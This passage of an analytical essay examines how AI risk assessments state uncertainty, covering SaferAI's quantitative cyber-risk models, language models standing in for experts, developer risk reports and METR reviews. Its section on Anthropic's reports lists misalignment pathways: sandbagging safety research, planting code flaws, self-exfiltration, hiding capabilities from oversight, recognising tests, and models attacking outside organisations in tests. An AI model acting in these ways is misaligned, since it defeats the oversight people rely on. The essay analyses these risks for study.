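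Adding more words to the bottom of the scale would probably not help. The volunteers in Illinois could hardly distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely", so there is little reason to think they would understand "extraordinarily unlikely" as a hundred times rarer than "exceptionally unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may interpret likelihood terms differently depending on how bad the outcome seems. It is better to use numbers that differ by factors of ten and to include the period, as in "less than one in 10,000 a year". The IPCC's rules allow this, saying that authors with enough information should preferably give a probability range or a full distribution without a verbal term, and that they should report numbers for extreme outcomes where possible.

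Very small probabilities also make it harder to keep likelihood and confidence apart. Suppose assessors calculate a risk of one in a million, but think there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something important, in which case the risk would be one in 100. Their overall probability is then about

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If they report "one in a million, with moderate confidence", they leave the reader to make this correction, and few readers will. The possible mistake belongs in the probability itself.

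When assessors can defend "below 1%" but nothing more precise, they should write that they cannot say how far below 1% the probability is, and list what they would need to know to narrow it down.

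## Estimating AI risk with numbers and elicited judgement

One way to narrow an uncertain probability is to divide the route to harm into parts and estimate each separately. The most detailed attempt to do this for AI is by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack.

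### From a threat model to dollars a year

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. SaferAI's lists allow 560 combinations, so the researchers favoured ones that are realistic, have been common in the past and are likely to change with AI. The nine they kept range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each scenario, the expected damage per year is

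attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimate these quantities for a world without useful AI, mostly from incident reports and statistics, and an outside expert reviews the estimates. To test whether this review catches errors, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and rewrote the reasons to match. The reviewer, who knew that some values might be false, questioned all three, but two of the objections were mild. For instance, the researchers had raised one probability from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. This is weak evidence that a reviewer who had not been warned would notice smaller errors.

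Nobody has good data on how AI changes the four quantities, so the next step relies on expert elicitation linked to test scores. The researchers choose about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a set of hacking tests. For each task, the experts imagine an AI model that reliably solves it and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate, for example, the chance that criminals with unrestricted access to that model would succeed. Afterwards, anyone can enter a new model's test score and read off an estimated risk.

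The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is meant to reduce overconfidence. For every estimate, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies within the range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them privately, without having to agree.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and calculates the expected damage. Because each run uses only one expert, it doesn't mix answers that rest on different views. For example, if one expert thinks AI will attract many more criminals but hardly help them, the simulation never pairs that expert's number of criminals with a colleague's high success rate.

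### What nine experts disagreed about

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. Even so, each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds.

The experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the probabilities. Disagreement about the first three grew as the imagined AI model became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

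Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some barely widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Each expert supplies about a ninth of the simulation runs, so a mistake like this becomes part of the final spread, and readers will take it for uncertainty about crime.

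The simulated damage was also very skewed. The average was above the middle half of the results, so more than three quarters of the runs were below average. A minority of very high values therefore strongly influenced the "expected damage", and a reader who saw only the average would not know this.

### A spread around an average

The experts' ranges describe epistemic uncertainty about averages. Each simulation run produces an average yearly loss, and the spread between runs shows how unsure the experts are about that average, but not how much losses vary by chance from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say they omitted nested simulation to keep the first version simple. Touzet and colleagues, whose author list overlaps with theirs, consider uncertainty about AI risk largely epistemic anyway, because there is little historical data and even developers cannot fully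 explain how their models work.

Readers can still easily misread the results because of this omission. In the invented example of 20 attempts a year, this kind of simulation would give 0.2 expected successes in half of its runs and 2 in the other half. Someone who took these figures as a forecast of next year would conclude that four or more successes are impossible, although the chance is about 7%.

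The difference is small for common crimes, because chance largely averages out over thousands of attacks, but large for a catastrophe, because a small chance of a huge loss can have the same average as a steady small loss. One of the method's stated aims is to support claims about the probability that a year's damage will exceed a given sum, and those claims must also account for chance variation.

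A few extreme attacks may account for much of the average damage, and people find it hard to allow for them when estimating that average. Murray and colleagues think this probably makes their totals too low, and recommend modelling extreme attacks separately.

### Language models standing in for experts

Elicitation from people was too expensive to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers instead prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

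On the ransomware scenario, which both the human experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk could be more than ten times as high as the model's. As a substitute for the experts, the model therefore did best on the probabilities, which were also where the experts varied least.

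The language model's ranges are a bigger concern. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms, the AI models available in 2025 appeared to *lower* the risk. Part of the explanation, according to the language model's written reasons, was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the language model's ranges were often much narrower and more symmetrical than those for a world without AI.

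A language model's habit of giving narrow, symmetric ranges can by itself reverse a result. Suppose the most likely number of attacks without AI is 10 a year, in a range from 5 to 100. The researchers calculate the average by adding the two ends of the range to four times the most likely value and dividing by six, which gives about 24. If the language model then gives 12 as the most likely number with AI, in a range from 8 to 16, the average is 12. The most likely number has risen by a fifth, but the average has halved. A finding that AI makes attacks less damaging could therefore come largely from the shape of the model's ranges.

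Jackson and colleagues, whose 2026 paper drew on a workshop with 22 experts, raise the more basic objection that using language models to estimate AI risk is circular, because the models are built in the same way as the systems that create the risk. As language models become more capable, they may recognise what they are being asked to assess and give biased or even strategic answers.

The ransomware comparison does not show that this has happened, because the low estimates resembled those of the more conservative human experts and nobody knows which group is right. The comparison could not have ruled this out either. In another test, SaferAI's researchers found that the language model's estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when they gave it scores from two similar benchmarks. This tests consistency, so an estimator with a constant bias would pass it.

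Adding more simulated experts will not help much if they share the same errors. With five independent experts, the typical error of the average is 55% smaller than one expert's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 8%, and with 50 experts it is only 10%. The 0.8 is an invented figure, but five characters played by one language model may well be that similar.

Some workshop participants still wanted researchers to keep testing simulated estimates, because few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons. This seems reasonable if a few human experts estimate a sample of the quantities in every scenario, and if the report gives the human and simulated results separately. Eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios currently have no human estimates of AI's effect to compare with the simulated ones. SaferAI's researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

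### When capabilities rise together

Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, but Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and each has either a 20% or a 60% chance of success, depending on how capable the AI model really is. The average for each step is 40%. An analyst who draws the five values independently will put the average chance of completing the attack at 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But if capability is high or low for all the steps together, the average is

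(0.2⁵ + 0.6⁵) / 2 ≈ 3.9%

Assuming independence also makes the worst case look less likely. The attack's true chance of success could be as high as 7.8%. The probability of that is one in 32 if the steps' chances of success vary independently, and one in two if they rise and fall together.

SaferAI's method avoids part of this error. Its experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, for an AI model with a stated test score, and each simulation run uses one expert's estimates. But the test score itself may be too low, because the testers did not elicit the model's full ability or because the model hid some of it. Every step of every scenario would then look harder than it is. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other parameter if they included it, but for now they assume that the scores are accurate. They also leave out the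 link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. In the invented example, such a link raised the average from 1.1 to 1.55 successful attacks a year.

Estimating the connection between every pair of parameters is impractical, because five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have 45. Each estimate is also uncertain, so adding it may not make the result more reliable. An easier check is to run the model twice, once with independent parameters and once with all of them rising and falling together. When the result is a product of the parameters, the second run gives the highest average that their individual ranges allow. If both results lead to the same decision, nobody has to estimate the connections.

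Bayesian networks deal with dependence more directly. They are diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. SaferAI uses simple ones. In January 2026, Jackson and a different group of co-authors proposed a more ambitious version, which the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues summarises. This version represents the whole system of attackers, AI capabilities and defences, rather than following one attack from start to finish. It is meant to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold at which, for example, a developer must pause deployment or submit to an audit.

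The five-step attack makes a small Bayesian network, with one box for the AI model's capability and an arrow from it to each step. This network needs only 11 probabilities. Larger networks quickly become unmanageable, because an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 rows. Standard networks also cannot represent loops, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other.

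The 2026 proposal lets analysts represent different kinds of uncertainty separately, but they also have to report them separately. The small network's final estimate is a 3.9% success rate, which combines uncertainty about the AI model's capability with chance in each attack. To keep the two apart, the analysts would report a success rate of 0.03% if capability is low and 7.8% if it is high, with equal weight on each.

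### Bands and written assumptions

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false impression of precision. Their method favours broad coverage over detail. Assessors work through a long classification of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and of the parts of society it could harm. For each serious hazard, they write out a chain of events, then choose one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a likelihood level defined by a range of odds.

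Probability bands such as 1% to 10% are easier to defend than exact figures, but the range becomes very wide when assessors multiply them. Murray and colleagues describe the suggested calculation as the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it, times the chance that harm follows. If each chance is between 1% and 10%, the result is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

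A band also does not separate chance from ignorance, so assessors have to make that distinction in the written record. The method's requirements for this record are stricter than most. For every chain of events, they must record their key assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, known biases, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. A reader who disagrees with the band can then find the assumption responsible.

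Under one questionable rule, assessors who disagree compare their reasons and then select the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid understating the risk. If two assessors differ by a factor of three on each of four steps, taking the higher figure every time gives a result nine times as high as taking the geometric mean at each step. Under EFSA's division of roles, decision-makers would choose how cautious to be after seeing the assessors' actual judgement. Assessors who follow the rule should at least record the estimates they rejected.

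### What a trial's interval leaves out

A randomised trial can replace some of this guesswork with a measurement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a trial, in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed the set.

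A trial that reports "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect one. In an invented example, a trial compares people with and without AI help, with about 76 people in each group, and 5% of each group succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly −7 to +7 percentage points. That range includes AI help more than doubling the success rate, from 5% to 12%, and also AI help lowering it.

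The interval covers chance variation in who was assigned to which group and who succeeded. It does not cover a change of AI model or a different kind of user. Developers have released much stronger models since mid-2025, and someone with laboratory training might gain more than a novice because they know which answers to trust, or less because they already know the answers.

The trial also covers only laboratory work. In SaferAI's terms, it provides evidence about part of one quantity, the chance of success. It cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack, because the researchers recruited the participants. More people could attempt one merely because they *believe* that AI will help them.

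A larger trial would not remove these uncertainties. Suppose the confidence interval runs from half to twice the measured effect, and the assessors think that newer models, other users and real conditions could together change the effect by a factor of five in either direction. If the two errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 5.8. A trial with four times as many people would reduce it only to about 5.2. A second trial with a newer model or more experienced users would be a better use of the money.

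Trials and elicitation can still correct each other. Murray and colleagues point out that trials can test only existing systems and that nobody can run a realistic one with state hackers, whereas experts can consider future AI models. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before cybersecurity trials and compare them with the results. One of their ransomware models already predicts that once AI can solve every task in one of the benchmarks, each criminal group will carry out noticeably more attacks that both lock and steal data. Security companies could check this, and if it does not happen, the experts' estimates for the scenario need revising.

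### Several models side by side

Participants in the 2026 workshop broadly agreed that assessing AI risk requires several models instead of a single best one, partly because people ask different questions. A regulator who wants to know whether a risk exceeds a limit needs a model that is accurate near the limit and unlikely to understate the risk. A company choosing between safeguards needs one that shows how each safeguard interrupts an attack.

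The other reason is that comparing models exposes their assumptions. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence in an answer should increase if models with different structures give similar results. If the results differ, analysts can look for the assumption that causes the difference. Models can also give different estimates of a risk but support the same decision. Suppose one model puts the damage at $50 million a year and another at $600 million, but both rank the same safeguard first. A company can buy that safeguard without knowing which estimate is better, but a regulator with a limit of $100 million has to resolve the difference because the estimates fall on opposite sides of the limit.

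Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share inputs. If testers failed to bring out an AI system's full capabilities, two models that use the same benchmark scores will both produce estimates that are too low, however different their diagrams look. Murray and colleagues similarly note that their own cross-checks cannot rule out both methods being wrong. Anyone who compares models should therefore list the data, tests and experts the models share.

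Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the models' results, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters give more weight to the models that have predicted best, and they can check those predictions against new weather every day. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so the weights would be one more expert judgement. Until there is something to base the weights on, publishing each model's result separately is more informative.

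## How frontier AI developers have stated uncertainty, 2023 to 2026

Outside researchers built the numerical models of AI risk described so far. The developers have mostly used words to state their own conclusions. Five questions help to compare their documents:

1. Is the claim well defined, so that someone could in principle find out whether it is true?
2. Do words such as "low" come with numerical ranges?
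3. Does the developer state its confidence separately from the likelihood?
4. Does it distinguish between chance, missing knowledge and missing pathways?
5. Does it name the uncertainties it could not include?

### Capability levels instead of likelihoods

A system card is a document about testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. For OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Its preliminary finding was that the model was ineffective at this. OpenAI printed the main reasons for doubt next to the finding. The testers could not fine-tune the model, and they used an earlier version that lacked relevant improvements in the released one. This answers the fifth question well, but OpenAI did not estimate how likely the finding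 was to hold for the released version.

OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how the way it handled the release might speed up competition between AI companies. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect. OpenAI published the direction of that prediction but no probabilities.

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI called these risk levels but defined them by what a model can do. A model was "low" for weapons if it was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. It was "high" if, among other things, its "meaningfully improved" help would let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create such a weapon. The levels do not cover how many people would try or how often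 they would succeed, so "medium risk" is not a statement about probability. The framework also included a process for finding categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified, an early acknowledgement of completeness uncertainty.

Other early frameworks dealt with uncertainty through safety margins. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic intended its warning thresholds to leave a sixfold buffer so that a model would not pass a dangerous level between tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) also included plans for early-warning tests with a buffer. These margins have the same weakness as EFSA's uncalibrated procedures, because nobody had estimated how often a sixfold buffer would be too small.

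In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and that it thought later revisions might reach that level within months. This is more useful than a plain "not reached" because readers learn how soon the answer could go out of date. Including a probability would have made it more useful still.

OpenAI's system cards from early 2025, such as the one for o3-mini, are a rare example of a developer separating chance from other uncertainty. OpenAI gave 95% confidence intervals for test scores and warned that they covered only the variation between repeated attempts at the same problems. They did not cover all the variation between problems, so they could be too narrow for small tests. OpenAI also described its results as a lower bound on the models' abilities, because better prompting or tools might improve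 performance. But it gave no interval for the step from scores to a capability level, or for wording such as "cannot rule out", which it used in 2026 about critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, according to Axios.

### Anthropic's first ratings of risk

In October 2025 Anthropic published a different kind of document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous, misaligned actions by the company's models that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. This claim is about risk itself, so it is more ambitious than a claim about a capability level. It is also harder to check, because "later" has no end date and, after a catastrophe, someone would have to work out how much the models of summer 2025 had contributed.

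In the pilot, Anthropic and METR were more careful about dates and missing text. Anthropic (2025) said the assessment relied largely on evidence up to August 20, about ten weeks before publication. It showed an internal review team and METR everything it removed from the public version, and asked both to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. METR (2025) also received written answers, interviewed key employees, and tried to mark where its conclusions depended on nonpublic evidence.

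In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risks from sabotage and from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Only the last rating includes a separate statement of uncertainty. A reader can guess that "very low but not negligible" lies between "very low" and "low", but cannot tell whether adjacent levels differ by a factor of two or a thousand.

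Anthropic explained the likelihood of sabotage with example cases instead of ranges. It would consider serious harm "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little supervision. The examples help readers see what would change Anthropic's assessment, but they give the least guidance between the two cases, which is where its models fell in February 2026.

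Anthropic quantified the harm it was most concerned about, which was sabotage that could make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by 50% or more relative to the existing risk. Without a figure for the existing risk, readers can't tell how large that increase is in absolute terms. A 50% increase would add half a percentage point to a 1% risk, but ten points to a 20% risk.

It was also unclear which event each rating covered. Anthropic planned to discuss both how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second could be much higher than the first, but the summary table has only one rating for each threat.

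Some later statements were comparisons. In an April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk very low, but higher than for previous models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded overall that the model did not advance capabilities beyond the company's most capable model. Comparisons are easier to test, because people can give two models the same tasks, but they inherit any mistake in the earlier assessment. If Anthropic had misjudged the risk from its most capable model, showing that Opus 4.8 was no more capable would not reveal the error.

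### The August 2026 re-rating

The August 2026 report covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model the company calls Model 2. Anthropic renamed the sabotage threat model "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and set out the argument for its rating in numbered claims.

Anthropic first divides the expected harm into covered and uncovered parts. The covered part comes from misalignment that arises naturally in training and does damage by one of eight pathways. For example, a model might hold back effort on safety research, hide flaws in code for later models to exploit, copy itself out of the company's systems, or undermine decisions in a major government. The uncovered part includes harm by any other pathway. It also includes misalignment that a person or an AI model introduced on purpose. In symbols,

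*R* = *R*(covered) + *R*(other pathways) + *R*(engineered)

Covered risk is then the sum of three terms, one for each type of misalignment. Each term is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
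| Unknown and severe, in a wide range of situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

Zvi Mowshowitz calls this decomposition an accounting identity, true by definition but of doubtful use if nobody can measure the terms. It is a little more useful than that, because it lets a critic dispute a particular cell, as Mowshowitz does with the "somewhat low" in the second row. If misalignment affects a wide range of situations and is still unknown, it has already got past the company's tests, so the safeguards will probably miss it too. The share not prevented has to be estimated for that case, and it may be much higher than for ordinary misbehaviour.

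Anthropic supports the "very low" in the same row with four arguments, two concluding that this kind of misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can together support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose an assessor starts at 50%, and each argument alone would lower that to 20% (invented figures). Four independent arguments would lower it to about 0.4%.

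But the arguments share an assumption. Anthropic's first numbered claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine deliberately the oversight that the company relies on. If that is wrong, much of the evidence loses its value, because a model that can hide its misalignment would look the same in tests as one that has none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail. Say the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the models can hide in this way, and would go back to 50% if they could. The overall probability is

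0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

Nearly all of this comes from the shared assumption. A fifth argument that relied on it would hardly help.

Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient for the uncovered pathways. Few risk assessments contain an explicit claim about their own completeness, so this is a good answer to part of the fourth question, but there is little evidence for it. Mowshowitz objects that the eight pathways are the ones Anthropic has thought about and prepared for, so its success with them is a poor guide to how it would cope with a surprise.

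The cybersecurity incidents that led to the new rating included three in which Anthropic's own models attacked outside organisations during tests. According to Mowshowitz, the claims still supported a rating of "very low" for covered risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it was less certain.

There are two ways to understand that choice. One is that the greater uncertainty made the harm more probable, so the evidence as a whole no longer supported "very low" and "low" was the correct rating. In the invented calculation, raising the chance of hidden capabilities from 10% to 20% doubles the result to about 10%, although the four arguments have not changed. Anthropic had reasons to doubt its arguments. For example, a series of failures at OpenAI was followed by the hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. After the hack, Anthropic was less confident that severe misalignment would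 not arise in ordinary training.

The other reading is that Anthropic kept the same estimate and added a margin of caution. EFSA would leave that margin to the decision-makers. Those who want a margin should add one under the first reading but not under this one, because Anthropic has already added it.

Mowshowitz also noticed that the overall rating could not have been "very low", even without the increase in uncertainty. Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. This assumes that the ratings mean the same thing throughout the report.

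The two ratings are also hard to compare because Anthropic changed the definition of the threat. The August definition excludes harm from honest mistakes by models, which the February one included. That change should lower the risk. The August definition also refers to "significantly harmful" future outcomes instead of "catastrophic" ones, which could raise it. Some readers misunderstood which event was being rated. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described this threat model as covering "smaller hazards".

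Anthropic lists four limitations of the argument. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and they might recognise tests more often. Their relevant capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale. They might also have forms of misalignment, limited to particular situations, that are harder to find and more harmful than it expects. This list is the clearest answer to the fifth question in any of Anthropic's reports, but it leaves unclear whether the "low" rating already allows for these possibilities. EFSA's assessors would have to say so either way for each possibility.

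The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which raised the concern that a developer that knows what the alignment tests will measure may train its models to do well on them. Claude may be right, but a review by one of the company's own models is open to the same objection of circularity that Jackson and colleagues raised about simulated experts.

The February report had listed real-time filters among the protections against known types of weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had left those filters off for contractors for eleven months, and that it downgraded a verdict from February. This correction in the August report had little to do with the difficulty of predicting AI, since an engineer can check whether a filter is on. Assessors who concentrate on deep uncertainties about future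 weapons can miss uncertainties about their own systems that a simple check would resolve.

### What METR accepted, and why

People who agree on a risk rating can have very different reasons for it, as METR's reviews show. In its May 2026 review of the assessment of automated research, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish this.

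Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, a small sample even for a simple question. If all 16 had been chosen at random and said that the model could not replace a junior researcher, up to 17% of all staff might still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. With 15 unanimous answers, the bound would rise only to 18%, but the error is a reason to be less confident in the rest of the survey.

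The more serious problem is that people are bad judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial published in 2025, software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. If Anthropic's employees share a bias of this kind, surveying a thousand of them would measure their average belief more precisely, but that belief would still be wrong.

METR accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Much of this evidence supports the conclusion but appeared only after the model's release, so it could not have justified Anthropic's confidence at the time. METR (2026) and METR's May review also set a useful example. They treat different versions of Anthropic's text separately and explain how the reviews differ, so readers know which argument each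 criticism concerns.

METR's other criticism in May was that Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research and had overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research before then. Anthropic changed its threshold, which by August was "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. The company said it had not reached this threshold but was less confident of that than before.

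"A doubling" is well defined only if the assessor specifies a measure of progress and a starting period. Mowshowitz points out that on one index of general capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month's progress by his estimate. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. An assessor could conclude from the first measure that progress was normal, or from the second that it was very fast. If AI had already made research 20% faster in the starting period, doubling that rate would give 2.4 times the rate without AI.

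In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because Anthropic meant the threshold as an early warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released alongside the review, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. More data may not solve this epistemic problem, because people first have to agree on what the data measure.

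Days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Recording this distinction is useful because challenging a forecast requires different evidence than challenging an observation.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed the misalignment rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think the monitoring was weaker than it appeared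 from outside.

How long a low risk rating stays accurate depends on why the risk is low. If models cannot yet do enough damage, the rating could become wrong after the next large improvement in capability. If the risk is low because alignment training works, the rating might also hold for a more capable model trained in the same way. Someone deciding whether to train that model cannot tell which case applies if the record contains only "low".

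Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which limits how much anyone can learn from a finding of low risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assessment would come out as "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought low and high risk equally likely should be only 56% sure that the risk is low after a "low" result. METR's review was fairly limited because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

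### The documents side by side

The table applies the five questions to the main documents.

| Document | Well-defined claim? | Ranges for likelihood words? | Separate confidence? | Kinds of uncertainty? | Gaps named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 system card, 2023 | Partly | No | No | No | Yes, for the test of autonomy |
| OpenAI's framework, 2023 | Partly; "meaningfully" is open | No | No | Only a search for unknown risks | In general terms |
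| OpenAI's o3-mini system card, 2025 | Partly | No | No | Yes, for test scores | Yes, for test scores |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, 2025 | Partly | No | No | No | Yes, for later revisions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Partly; two risks share one rating | No | For one rating of four | No | Partly |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Partly; the definition changed | No | For some claims, not the overall rating | Partly; covered and uncovered risk | Yes, four limitations |

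The second column of answers is the easiest to improve, because a developer could publish a scale like EFSA's without doing any new research. Its staff would probably find that they disagree about what "very low" means, which would be useful to know before the next report.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Anthropic's August report is a partial exception because its claims are structured, but they follow no common standard. Readers cannot compare its "low" rating with one from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or be sure how it compares with Anthropic's own rating six months earlier.

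### What the law requires

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, a category that includes weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They can express these estimates in numbers or words, as a score, matrix, probability distribution or other adequate format. The code gives "moderate" as an example of a qualitative score, so "low" with no further detail could also be an acceptable format.

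The code is stricter about margins. Signatories must define levels of risk and decide which they will accept, with a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty. They must consider whether the model might improve after the assessment, whether the tests failed to bring out its full abilities, and how well the safeguards work. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing the model would no longer hold. METR's reason for accepting Anthropic's August rating would belong in that description, because the rating holds only while the models' capabilities remain limited. However, developers send these reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

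California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law does not specify what probability counts as "material", or a format for stating likelihood, confidence or uncertainty.

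Anthropic's February report used "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than by this legal definition, to refer to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats. The company explained this in a footnote and said it would address legal definitions in separate documents. An incident that killed 60 people could therefore be a catastrophe under SB 53 but far too small for the February ratings. A reader who applied those ratings to the legal definition could underestimate the risk.

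SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A cautious lawyer might prefer "low" to "less than 1% a year", because the number gives a regulator more to examine. The exception should reduce that worry for a developer that has recorded the evidence and reasoning behind its number.

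## A complete uncertainty record for one AI threat model

The single table below records the evidence and reasoning behind the risk estimate for the invented cyberattack example. It is an illustration, not an existing standard, though most of its fields have precedents. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to log the steps, assumptions and evidence for every route to harm. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a register that also gives each claim a scope, a date, a responsible party and a list of known blind spots.

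### The record

The top of the record defines the event and names the person responsible for updating the record. The event is at least one successful attack in 2027, using the earlier definitions of an attempt and a success, applied to version 1 of the AI model. The assessors estimate its probability at 53%, the average of 18% and 88%.

| Link | Quantity | Estimate and spread | Chance or lack of knowledge | Pedigree | Assumption | Evidence that would change it | Last check |
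|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
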